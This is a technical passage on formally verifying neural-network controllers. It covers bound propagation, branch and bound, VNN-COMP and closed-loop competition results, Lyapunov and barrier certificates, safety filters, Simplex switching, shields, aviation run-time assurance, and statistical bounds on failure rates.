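In a closed loop, verifiers search for a violation by simulating runs, often from the corners of the set of starting states. One benchmark in the closed-loop competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe is a simplified aeroplane. JuliaReach, one of the four competing verifiers, simulated it with every variable starting at its highest permitted value and found in two seconds that the aeroplane drifted too far sideways within seven control steps. Simulations contain small numerical errors, so before reporting a violating run, JuliaReach and another competitor, CORA, recompute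 it with sets of states wide enough to contain those errors.

### Bounding the output

Interval bound propagation tracks a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $2x - 1$ goes from −1 to 1, so the first ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1. $0.5 - x$ goes from 0.5 to −0.5, so the second outputs something between 0 and 0.5. Adding the two ranges gives a $y$ between 0 and 1.5. Since 1.5 is more than 1.2, the verifier must return "unknown". The bound is correct but loose, because it adds the first ReLU's maximum, which occurs at $x = 1$, to the second's, which occurs at $x = 0$.

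Linear relaxation bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, so the bounds still depend on the input. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, a tutorial for control engineers, presents a widely used version called CROWN. If a ReLU's input $z$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, its output never rises above the line that joins the two ends of its graph:

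$$\max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

For the first ReLU, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, and the line works out as $x$. For the second, $l = -0.5$ and $u = 0.5$, and the line is $0.5 - 0.5x$. Their sum is a bound on the output:

$$y \;\le\; x + 0.5 - 0.5x \;=\; 0.5 + 0.5x \;\le\; 1$$

This proves the claim without any splitting. In a network with many layers, CROWN computes such bounds recursively from the weights to produce a linear upper and lower bound on each output. The bound in this example is still somewhat loose, since at $x = 0.5$ it allows an output of 0.75, while the network's real output is 0. Everett notes that such relaxations become looser as the set of inputs grows.

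### Splitting the problem

Smaller sets of inputs give tighter bounds. If the verifier splits the range at $x = 0.5$, it can prove the claim even with plain intervals. From 0 to 0.5 the first ReLU is off, so $y$ is between 0 and 0.5. From 0.5 to 1 the second is off, so $y$ is between 0 and 1. Both maxima are below 1.2.

Branch and bound repeats this as often as necessary. The verifier bounds the network's outputs on each part, sets aside the parts for which the bound proves the claim, and splits the others again. Its speed depends heavily on which part it chooses to split. To find the full range of outputs, one method in Everett's tutorial first runs the network on random inputs and records the range of the results. It then stops splitting any part whose bounds lie inside that range, because splitting it further could not tighten the final answer.

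Splitting the inputs suits controllers, which often have few of them. Halving each of five inputs gives 32 parts, but halving each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image would give $2^{3072}$, far too many to check. For networks with many inputs, verifiers split on the ReLUs instead, with a given ReLU on in one part and off in the other. Since a network with every ReLU fixed is linear, this method always reaches an answer in principle, though the number of parts can grow exponentially, as the NP-completeness of the problem suggests. In the example, splitting the input at $x = 0.5$ also fixes both ReLUs, since both switch there.

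### How far this gets with single networks

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures how well verifiers handle a network without a plant. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 verifiers from 11 teams, up from eight teams the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million.

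The table shows the four verifiers that solved the most instances and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that the organisers use as a baseline. A "wrong answer" can also be a claimed violation without a valid example.

| Verifier | Violations found | Properties proved | Share of instances solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 92.1% | 0 |
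| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 78.2% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 46.0% | 14 |

The winner in both years, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. It adjusts the slopes of its bounding lines to make the bounds as tight as possible, and it builds the on/off assumptions about ReLUs into those bounds. SuperSimple runs projected gradient descent and then computes linear bounds, but never splits. It found 85 per cent as many violations as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs. So most of the known violations were easy to find, while most of the proofs needed splitting or better bounds. The runner-up, Vibecheck, is largely the work of Claude Code, an AI programming agent that its developers used over two months to produce it.

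Almost a third of the instances behind the 93.8 per cent figure concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. It solved 91 per cent of the rest. Teams can tune their verifiers to each benchmark, which an engineer with a new network can't copy directly. The organisers want to reduce this tuning.

The size of a network is also a poor guide to the strength of the guarantee. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the network with 138 million weights, but some of them allow changes to only a single pixel. In a benchmark on indoor robots, the network must still recognise an object after the camera has moved by a hundredth of a millimetre. For two transformer-based image classifiers, each colour value may change by one level out of 255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances for these classifiers, which label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test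 images correctly. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, no verifier proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found violations of 36.

Small networks with few inputs are easier to verify. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. *Reluplex* was tested on networks from this set in 2017. Its checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 instances, each pairing a network with a property, within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. They proved that the property holds in 139 instances and found violations in the other 47.

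### Wrong answers and rounding error

Verifiers are programs and can contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 wrong answers, but 955 of them came from Agate, an unfinished verifier in which a last-minute bug had garbled the counterexamples.

Wrong proofs are harder to catch than wrong claims of a violation. The judges can check a claimed violation by running the network on the supplied input, but they count a claimed proof as wrong only if another verifier produces a valid counterexample. A verifier called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. It had received penalties on other benchmarks, including seven on one. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed most of the cases with known violations, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. The competition therefore offers little evidence about whether all 200 of ACT's proofs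 are correct.

Two benchmarks are meant to fill this gap. One consists of logic puzzles encoded as networks, so the right answers are known in advance. The other contains planted violations that gradient search rarely finds, and α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer on this benchmark. Some "proofs" in the competition were not strict proofs, because SobolBox relies on samples for its positive answers, and NNV and n2v can fall back on a method that gives only a statistical guarantee. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

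Rounding causes a further problem. Suppose the claim is that the small network's output $y$ never exceeds 1 for permitted inputs, which is true. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints. One verifier could therefore prove the claim while another "refuted" it with an input slightly above 1, which is outside the permitted range and gives an output slightly above 1. Both answers could count as correct.

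Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted range, and the judges compute the output themselves with fixed versions of the software. If that output violates the property, the counterexample is accepted and any verifier that claimed a proof is penalized. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, and so do any that claimed a proof.

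One of the cruise control benchmarks in the competition's second track seems to contain such a case. Of its 50 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and found violations in the other 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found violations in 17. At least one instance must therefore have received both answers, yet no tool received a penalty. The rules allow that only when the counterexample is borderline. As Ladner and colleagues admit, the judges' own computation also involves rounding, so the rule makes borderline verdicts repeatable but not necessarily correct. For a real controller, it is safer to prove a property that holds with some margin, as the bound of 1.2 does in the example.

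### Carrying the set through the plant

An ACAS Xu proof covers one piece of advice at a time. To show that two aircraft or two cars stay apart, a verifier has to compute the reachable set of the closed loop, which contains every state the system can reach from the given starting states.

For the cruise controller, the verifier starts with the box of initial positions and speeds and bounds the commands that the network can issue anywhere in it. It then uses the plant's equations to bound every state the cars can pass through in the next 0.1 seconds under any of those commands. The states at the end of that interval form the starting set for the next command. If no set computed over 50 rounds contains a state with too small a gap, the property is proved for the full five seconds. To cover unlimited time, engineers usually use certificates such as Lyapunov and barrier functions.

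Each round adds some states that cannot occur, and the next round starts from these as well. Everett describes this compounding as a fundamental challenge of closed loops. A simple plant shows how large the error can become. Let the next state be $x + u$ and the command be $u = -0.5x$, so that the true state halves at every step. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, the command lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding these intervals gives a next state between −1.5 and 1.5, so the computed set has grown although the true one has shrunk. After ten steps, the computed set extends to about 58 in each direction and the true one to 0.001. This happens because the intervals do not record that a high state always comes with a low command.

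A zonotope keeps that connection. It describes a set as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Here the state is $x = e_1$, the command is $-0.5e_1$, and their sum is $0.5e_1$, which is exact. When a zonotope passes through a ReLU whose sign is uncertain, the verifier adds a new unknown to cover the error of the linear approximation. Applied to the two-ReLU network, this gives

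$$y = 0.375 + 0.25e_1 + 0.25e_2 + 0.125e_3$$

where $e_1$ represents the input and $e_2$ and $e_3$ the two approximation errors. The highest possible value is 1, as with CROWN. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of the unknowns and can therefore describe curved sets.

Taylor models do a similar job for the plant's differential equations. A Taylor model is a polynomial in time and the starting state, plus an interval that is certain to contain the error. In the cruise control benchmark, for example, a car's acceleration $a$ follows $\dot a = -2a$ when the commanded acceleration is zero. From a starting value $a_0$, the first terms of the Taylor series give

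$$a(t) \approx a_0\,(1 - 2t + 2t^2)$$

After 0.1 seconds this is $0.82a_0$, and the neglected terms are at most 0.14 per cent of $a_0$, so one polynomial covers every starting value and every moment between two commands. CROWN-Reach, the closed-loop counterpart of α,β-CROWN, combines Taylor models of the plant with linear bounds on the network. JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes.

### How far this gets with closed loops

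The networks in the 2026 closed-loop competition are far smaller than those in VNN-COMP. None has more than a thousand neurons or 12 inputs. The table shows some of Sasaki and colleagues' results for the three verifiers that model a controller issuing commands at fixed intervals.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
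| Quadrotor | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Proved only for a far smaller starting set |
| Double pendulum, first controller | Unknown | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, second controller | Violated, 6 s | Violated, 1 s | Violated, 0.4 s |
| Navigation, standard training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
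| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | No result | Proved only for half the range of starting speeds |

The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has to climb to about one metre and stay there. It may start up to 0.4 metres from the reference point in each direction and at up to 0.4 metres per second. CORA proved success from this whole set of starting states in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to divide the set into 1,024 parts and took nearly an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with the limits reduced from 0.4 to 0.004 in all six variables, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. In simulations the controller seemed to work from the full set, so the obstacle was the looseness of the bounds.

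In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another and must obey a speed limit that falls as they get closer. No verifier has proved that it does so for the full starting set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the limit's curved shape, since the limits in all the other benchmarks have straight edges. The starting set probably contributes. At the closest and fastest starting point, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so a computed set that overestimates the speed by just 2 per cent violates the property. JuliaReach's success with half the starting speeds fits this explanation.

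Frequent commands also make a proof harder. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, which means 500 rounds of computation. CORA proved the property only for a starting set reduced to 40 per cent of its original width in every variable, and CROWN-Reach produced no answer. Progress from year to year has been modest. The 2026 competition reused the 12 benchmarks from 2025. JuliaReach became considerably faster, but the list of solved and unsolved cases hardly changed.

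### Same controller, different model

All these proofs are about a model of the system, and two of the benchmarks show how much the choice of model matters. One is the pendulum mentioned earlier, whose controller passes if it acts at intervals and fails if it acts continuously. The pendulum has to be within a certain range of angles from half a second onwards. The verifier immrax, which models the controller as acting continuously, simulated the pendulum from the largest permitted angle and speed, and the pendulum reached that range too late. The network and the pendulum's equations are the same in both cases. Digital controllers act at intervals, so the model with intervals is more realistic. But because this controller fails when it reacts without delay, it probably passed by a thin margin, and an engineer who changed the sampling rate would need a new proof.

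VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, tells pilots to climb or descend, and the uncertain part of the model is how the pilot responds. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another one and is descending towards it. The vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for the next ten seconds. When the system advises against descending, the benchmark lets the pilot pull up at one of three accelerations, between a quarter and a third of the acceleration of gravity. CORA and CROWN-Reach checked the requirement for two kinds of pilot, one who always chooses the middle acceleration and one who always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

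| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot who makes the middle choice | Pilot who makes the worst choice |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, whether the same networks meet the requirement depends entirely on how hard the pilot pulls up. If the advice comes at once, the benchmark's equations give a smallest gap of about 103 feet for the middle choice of acceleration, which meets the requirement, and 98 feet for the weakest, which does not. The violations at 25.5 feet per second are not evidence against the networks, because no advice could have prevented them. Even a pilot who starts from a gap of 129 feet and pulls up as hard as the benchmark allows from the first second gets to within 99.5 feet. A violation can therefore mean that the specification is impossible to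 meet.

The original specification must hold for every sequence of choices the pilot might make, and neither test fully establishes that it does. The choice that brings the aircraft closest in one second is not always the worst in the long run, because it can change the advice that follows. Both tests also assume that the pilot obeys immediately.

### Making the proof easier

Engineers can train a network so that it is easier to verify. The two navigation controllers in the competition have the same structure, and both steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. The training procedure for one of them used small sets of states instead of single states and adjusted the weights according to the network's response to each whole set. This favours networks that give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the computed sets grow more slowly. CORA took 2 seconds for this controller and 412 for the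 standard one, and CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 25 parts instead of 640.

Training a network to make proofs easier probably worsens its performance. Sasaki and colleagues do not compare how well the two controllers drive in the navigation task, but figures exist for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, ordinary networks classify more than 95 per cent of the test images correctly. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that rank among the best of those trained for provable robustness. One, trained for changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 in each colour value, classifies 83.5 per cent correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66 per cent that the classification is correct and that no such change alters it. For a network trained for changes of up to 8 levels, the figures are 57 and 35 per cent.

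A second approach replaces the network with something simpler. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) train a decision tree to imitate a network. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the speed is above 3, that leads to an action. The training resembles the remedy for compounding error described earlier, with the network as the expert, but gives more weight to the states in which a wrong action would do the most harm. Each path through the tree covers a box of states that all lead to the same action, so a verifier has far fewer cases to consider than with a network. The paper reports a tree that provably never loses a simple version of the video game Pong, and another that provably stabilises a pole on a cart. In these tests, the trees performed as well as the networks they imitated.

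The proof holds only for the decision tree, so the tree has to control the vehicle, and the network can be used only to train it. The tree's tests also need inputs with a clear meaning, such as positions and speeds. A tree that tested the brightness of single pixels would have to be enormous to recognise a pedestrian.

For controllers that use a camera, engineers can replace the camera with a generative model, a second network that produces an image from a description of the scene. VNN-COMP includes an example in which a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The generative model takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and passes the image it produces to the controller. Together, the two networks form a single network with four inputs instead of thousands. The property to be proved is that the controller's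 output stays close to that of a simple piecewise-linear controller. If it does, the simple controller can replace the network in a closed-loop analysis. Nine verifiers solved all 60 instances, and the property holds in 59 of them.

The proof covers only pictures that the generative model can produce, so it gives no guarantee about real images. The generated pictures may also not match the scene they are supposed to show. Another VNN-COMP benchmark tests this for pictures of a car at a given distance, using a second network to estimate the distance from the picture. The verifiers found violations in 12 of the 21 instances, so either the picture or the estimate was off by more than the permitted margin. For the taxiing aircraft, two numbers have to represent all variation in the runway's appearance, and the proof does not cover a puddle or shadow that the generative model never learned to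 produce.

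## Guaranteeing safety with a certificate or a safety filter

A verifier that follows the closed loop step by step can cover only a finite number of steps, and its bounds loosen as it proceeds. Engineers can avoid these limits in two ways. They can find a certificate, a function of the state that reduces a claim about all future time to conditions on single states. Or they can leave the network unanalysed and add a safety filter, a separate component that overrides any command that could lead to an unsafe state. The proof then concerns only the filter and the plant, so it holds whatever the network does.

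### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function proves that a system is stable, which here means that it settles at a chosen target state, as a drone settles into a hover. The usual comparison is with energy. A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction, so it ends up at the bottom, and nobody has to calculate its path to know this. For a closed loop $\dot x = f(x)$ with target $x^*$, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, use the standard conditions:

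$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; \nabla V(x)^{\mathsf T} f(x) < 0 \;\text{ for every other } x$$

The last expression is the rate at which $V$ changes as the system moves. If the conditions hold throughout a set that the system cannot leave, every run that starts in the set converges to the target. Engineers call the set of all starting states that lead to the target the target's region of attraction.

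If the plant moves in steps, $V$ has to be lower after each step. The plant from the previous section, whose state $x$ halves at every step while its interval bounds grow, shows the advantage of this approach. With $V = x^2$, the next value is $(0.5x)^2 = 0.25x^2$, so $V$ falls by three quarters at every step, for any starting state and any number of steps.

A barrier function $B$ proves that a system never reaches an unsafe state. It must be at least zero on all starting states, negative on all unsafe states, and rising wherever it equals zero. For a run to become unsafe, $B$ would have to fall below zero, which the third condition rules out.

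*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two state variables. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe states form a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The barrier function is $B = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$. It is at least 0.64 on the starting states and negative on the unsafe disc, whose nearest point is 1.83 from the origin. On the circle where $B$ is zero, $B$ increases over time at a rate of at least 0.3, so no run leaves the circle.

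Cao and colleagues use a language model to propose both the barrier function and the controller, which are formulas rather than networks. They then check the conditions with SMT solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a formula. In the example, the solver ran out of time on the boundary condition, which contains a cosine. The language model wrote a proof of that condition in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core checks every step, and the third attempt passed. Cao and colleagues verified certificates for 81 of 105 test problems in this way.

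### Training a certificate

For a neural controller, a formula this simple rarely works, so researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate. They sample states and adjust the network's weights to reduce a penalty that is zero wherever the conditions hold. For the third Lyapunov condition, the penalty is $\max(0, \nabla V(x)^{\mathsf T} f(x))$. A verifier of the kind described in the previous section then searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition. If it finds one, researchers add that state to the training data and resume training. If it proves there are none, the network is a valid certificate.

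*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) gives typical settings. Training starts with 30,000 pairs of states, each counterexample enters the data with 20 slightly altered copies, and the loop runs for at most 100 rounds. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls pairing an imprecise learner with an exact verifier unintuitive, but reports that it works on many different problems.

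The loop may never end, because a correction in one place can create a violation in another. Li and colleagues found that counterexamples accumulate unless training starts from a controller and certificate that almost work, so they added a preparatory stage. They tested the two stages separately and together on a cart that balances a pole. The loop alone never produced a controller that passed any check. After the preparatory stage alone, all the simulated runs they sampled converged, but the proof failed every time. With both stages, the proof succeeded every time. A controller can therefore work well in simulation while its certificate still has a violation somewhere, and even one violation invalidates the proof.

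A trained network is also never exactly zero at the target, so small violations near it are unavoidable. Li and colleagues therefore exclude a small region around the target and prove that every run enters that region and stays there. This guarantee is enough for a drone that is allowed to hover a centimetre from its target.

### The largest certified systems

The table shows how far two projects got. "States" counts the variables that describe the system, such as positions and speeds.

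| System | States | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart (Li) | 4 | Convergence proved | 21 hours to check |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane (Li) | 6 | Proved only that it stays within a set | 58 hours to check |
| Full quadrotor (Li) | 12 | Over a million simulated runs converged; no proof | – |
| Road network (Alavi) | 1,000 | Safety proved, if the system is monotone | 9 minutes in total |
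| Network of oscillators (Alavi) | 13,659 | Safety proved, if the system is monotone | 13 minutes in total |

The last two rows come from *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026). A system is monotone if raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable later. For example, adding cars to one stretch of road never reduces the number of cars further on. In a monotone system, the highest possible outcome from a box of states comes from the box's top corner, so one simulation covers the whole box. The oscillator network needed only 13,666 simulator queries. Two rival methods failed to finish on a standard test system once it had three state variables.

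The method applies only to systems assumed to be monotone, and the unsafe states must be those where some quantity is too high. A pendulum isn't monotone in its angle and speed, because pushing it further to the right makes it swing further to the left later. Alavi and colleagues argue that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But such embeddings in effect track an upper and a lower bound for each variable, so they can become as loose as interval bounds.

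Without such structure, the limit in 2025 and 2026 was around six states. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) reports that Lyapunov training with exact verification has reached six to twelve, but Li and colleagues' twelve-state result is supported only by simulation. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), the check for a factory robot arm took five to ten hours with the faster of two methods. For systems with random disturbances, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reached five states. The Lyapunov benchmark in the 2026 network verification competition has six inputs and, according to Ladner and colleagues, 275 weights.

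Verification time depends less on the number of neurons than on the number of regions into which the verifier must divide the state space. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) checked a network with 512 hidden neurons in under three minutes, using about 9,000 regions. Checking a network a quarter of that size for a different system took three million regions and 36 minutes.

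### Filtering the commands

A barrier function for a fixed controller proves that this controller is safe. A control barrier function proves something more modest, that in every permitted state at least one safe command exists. A filter can then insist on such a command. Write $h$ for the function, with $h \ge 0$ in the permitted states. The filter accepts a command $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(x)$$

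where $\alpha$ is a positive number. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. At the boundary, it may not fall at all. Vertovec and colleagues use this condition, and the theorem they cite guarantees that the system can then stay in the permitted set indefinitely.

Take a car with speed $v$ at distance $d$ from a stationary obstacle, and assume that it can brake at $a = 6$ metres per second squared. It needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop, so a suitable function is $h = d - v^2/(2a)$. This is the condition from the hand-written cruise control rule described earlier, with the obstacle standing still. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), the car must be at least 33.3 metres away. The distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed changes at rate $u$, so the filter's condition becomes

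$$-v - \frac{v\,u}{a} \ge -\alpha h, \qquad\text{or}\qquad u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the highest acceleration the filter permits at 20 metres per second is as follows.

| Distance to obstacle | $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | 2 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 43.3 m | 10 m | −3 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |

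If the network commands an acceleration of 1 at a distance of 60 metres, the filter passes it on. At 43.3 metres, the filter replaces it with −3, the permitted command closest to 1. With several commands at once, such as steering and braking, the filter finds the closest permitted combination by solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

Now suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If an obstacle appears 33.3 metres ahead, the filter classes the situation as just safe and brakes as hard as it can, but the car hits the obstacle at 11.5 metres per second, or about 42 kilometres per hour. The proof is still valid because it assumes the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. A designer can assume 4 instead, but then the car keeps 50 metres from obstacles on dry roads too. If the designer assumes ice, with braking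 at 1, the distance grows to 200 metres.

The calculation also assumes that the filter acts continuously. A filter that acts every 0.1 seconds must accept a command only if the car can still stop after obeying it for 0.1 seconds. A car that holds 20 metres per second covers 2 metres in that time, so it needs 35.3 metres in total to stop. If the network may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, the car covers 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 metres per second, from which it needs another 34.0 metres to stop. The safe distance is then 36.0 metres, or 53.0 on the wet road.

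Slow brakes increase the stopping distance more than slow computation does. If the car responded to commands with the same lag as in the cruise control benchmark, it would need 42.6 metres to stop instead of 33.3, even with a filter that acted continuously.

### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), switches to a different controller instead of adjusting single commands. It combines a capable controller that nobody can verify, a simple one that engineers have proved safe, and a switch between them. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight control software has a second controller behind it based on the older 747's control laws. A neural network can replace the sophisticated software.

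Before each control period, the switch checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if the capable one had control for one more period and issued the worst possible command. For the braking car, the simple controller is "brake fully", and the calculation is the one above. At 20 metres per second, the network drives when the car is more than 36.0 metres from the obstacle, and the switch applies full braking at any shorter distance.

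Switching to a backup braking controller requires less mathematics than a control barrier function, because engineers need to prove only that one controller works from a known set of states. The ride is rougher, however, since full braking replaces a command that may have needed only a small correction. If the network regained control as soon as the distance allowed, it might speed up and trigger the brakes again within a second, so designers usually require an additional margin before handing control back.

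### Shields from temporal logic

Both designs so far keep a number above zero, but some requirements depend on the order of events, such as "after opening, the valve must stay open for three steps". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) proposes computing the filter, called a shield, from such a requirement written in temporal logic.

A program translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the run one step at a time and tracks whether a violation has occurred. Engineers supply a finite model of the surroundings, listing what can happen after each action. The program combines the two into a game in which the controller must avoid a violation whatever the surroundings do. It marks every state with a violation as lost, then marks every state where each available action could lead to a lost state, repeating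 this second step until it finds no new ones. The shield permits every action that cannot lead to a lost state and blocks the rest.

A coarse version of the braking car illustrates the computation, with speeds of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the car changes its speed by at most one, then moves that many cells, and it must not pass the obstacle's cell. At speed 2 with no cells left, even braking carries the car one cell too far, so the state is lost. At speed 3 with two cells left, braking leads to that lost state and any other action causes a crash, so this state is also lost. At speed 3 with three cells left, braking is safe and is the only permitted action. At speed 2 with three cells left, the car may brake or hold its speed but not accelerate.

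The shield can give the network a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or replace a forbidden action afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues also used the shield during training, so that the network could learn without crashing.

A shield can enforce a requirement only if any violation happens at a definite moment. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is in use and must eventually visit the break room. A shield can keep the robot out of the conference room, but it can't enforce the visit to the break room, because a robot that keeps postponing the visit never takes a forbidden step.

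Shielding is also limited by its need for a finite model, which can become very large. If six variables each take 100 values, the game has a trillion states. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) lists shielding among the approaches that provide no practical formal guarantee for neural network controllers. This is a fair assessment for drones, since nobody has a finite model of a drone that is both sound and small. But it is too harsh for a valve or a warehouse robot on a grid, where the finite model can be exact and the guarantee covers the network and shield together. The paper's own method trains controllers that can be proved safe only for a fixed number of steps.

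### How filters fail

All three designs guarantee that the system stays safe as long as the model is correct, but not that the system performs its task.

Sensing errors are the most serious weakness, because a filter computes its limits from measurements. If a speedometer shows 19 metres per second when the car is doing 20, the filter underestimates the stopping distance by 3.2 metres. A margin can cover such an error, but it can't cover a camera system's failure to detect a pedestrian, because the filter then treats the road as empty and permits everything. Statistical monitors that flag unfamiliar images can help, but they don't restore the safety proof.

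A filter also fails when no safe action is left. If a crate falls off a lorry 20 metres ahead of the car, the car hits it at 12.6 metres per second even if it brakes immediately at 6 metres per second squared. Full braking is still the best response, but the guarantee no longer applies, because the proof covers only runs that start in the permitted set and the crate has put the car outside it. Requirements can also conflict. If a car must brake for an obstacle while another car follows too closely, there may be no command that avoids both collisions. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback controller must be able to keep it flying.

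Constant intervention is a less dramatic problem, but a more common one when designers choose generous margins. The filter in the table prevents a car travelling at 20 metres per second from accelerating within 53 metres of an obstacle. A network trained without the filter may constantly command more acceleration than this limit allows, in which case the filter controls the car most of the time. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 reduces the distance to 37.3 metres, but the car then has to brake later and harder. A network trained with the filter can learn to issue commands that rarely need correction.

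### Run-time assurance in aircraft

ASTM International turned these designs into an aviation standard, F3269, which it published for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and broadened to other aircraft in 2021. The standard describes how to limit the behaviour of a "complex function", one that engineers cannot certify by conventional methods. In what is essentially the Simplex design, a safety monitor watches the aircraft, and a switch hands control to a recovery function when the monitor detects that a limit is near. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function need conventional assurance, but the complex function doesn't, so complying with the standard doesn't show how well a neural network in that role performs.

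In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), Cofer, Amundson and colleagues applied the 2017 version to a taxiing aircraft that uses a neural network to estimate its position relative to the centre line from camera images. Boeing supplied the problem under Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In the demonstration, the added monitors and recovery functions kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because an aircraft on the ground can stop. A demonstration with known defects is good evidence that the mechanism works, but it does not show how often the monitors would miss unanticipated defects.

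The X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, is a harder case because it flies. Between December 2022 and September 2023, DARPA and the US Air Force made 21 test flights in which learned controllers flew it, including mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the learned controller off and take over, so they served as both the switch and the trusted fallback. DARPA reported that they never had to switch it off during the dogfights. This is evidence that the controllers stayed within limits that experienced pilots accepted, but 21 flights would probably not reveal a fault that appears once in a thousand flights.

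## Bounding the success rate from trials

Trials can put an upper bound on how often a controller fails, with a known chance that the bound is wrong, but they can't prove that it never fails. The calculation needs only a count of successes and failures from independent trials, run under the conditions the promise covers.

### The exact binomial bound

Suppose an engineer puts the cruise controller through 20 randomly chosen braking encounters, and it keeps the safe distance in all of them. Its true failure rate $q$ could still be well above zero. If $q$ were 5 per cent, 20 successes in a row would have a probability of $0.95^{20}$, or 36 per cent, so the engineer can't rule that rate out. If $q$ were 30 per cent, the probability would be below 0.1 per cent. The upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to the error the engineer accepts, here 5 per cent:

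$$(1-q)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 0.139$$

So the engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the controller fails in at most 13.9 per cent of encounters.

Clopper and Pearson published the general version in 1934. With $k$ successes in $n$ trials and an accepted error of $\delta$, the lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the success rate solves

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, \underline{p}^{\,i}\,(1-\underline{p})^{n-i} = \delta$$

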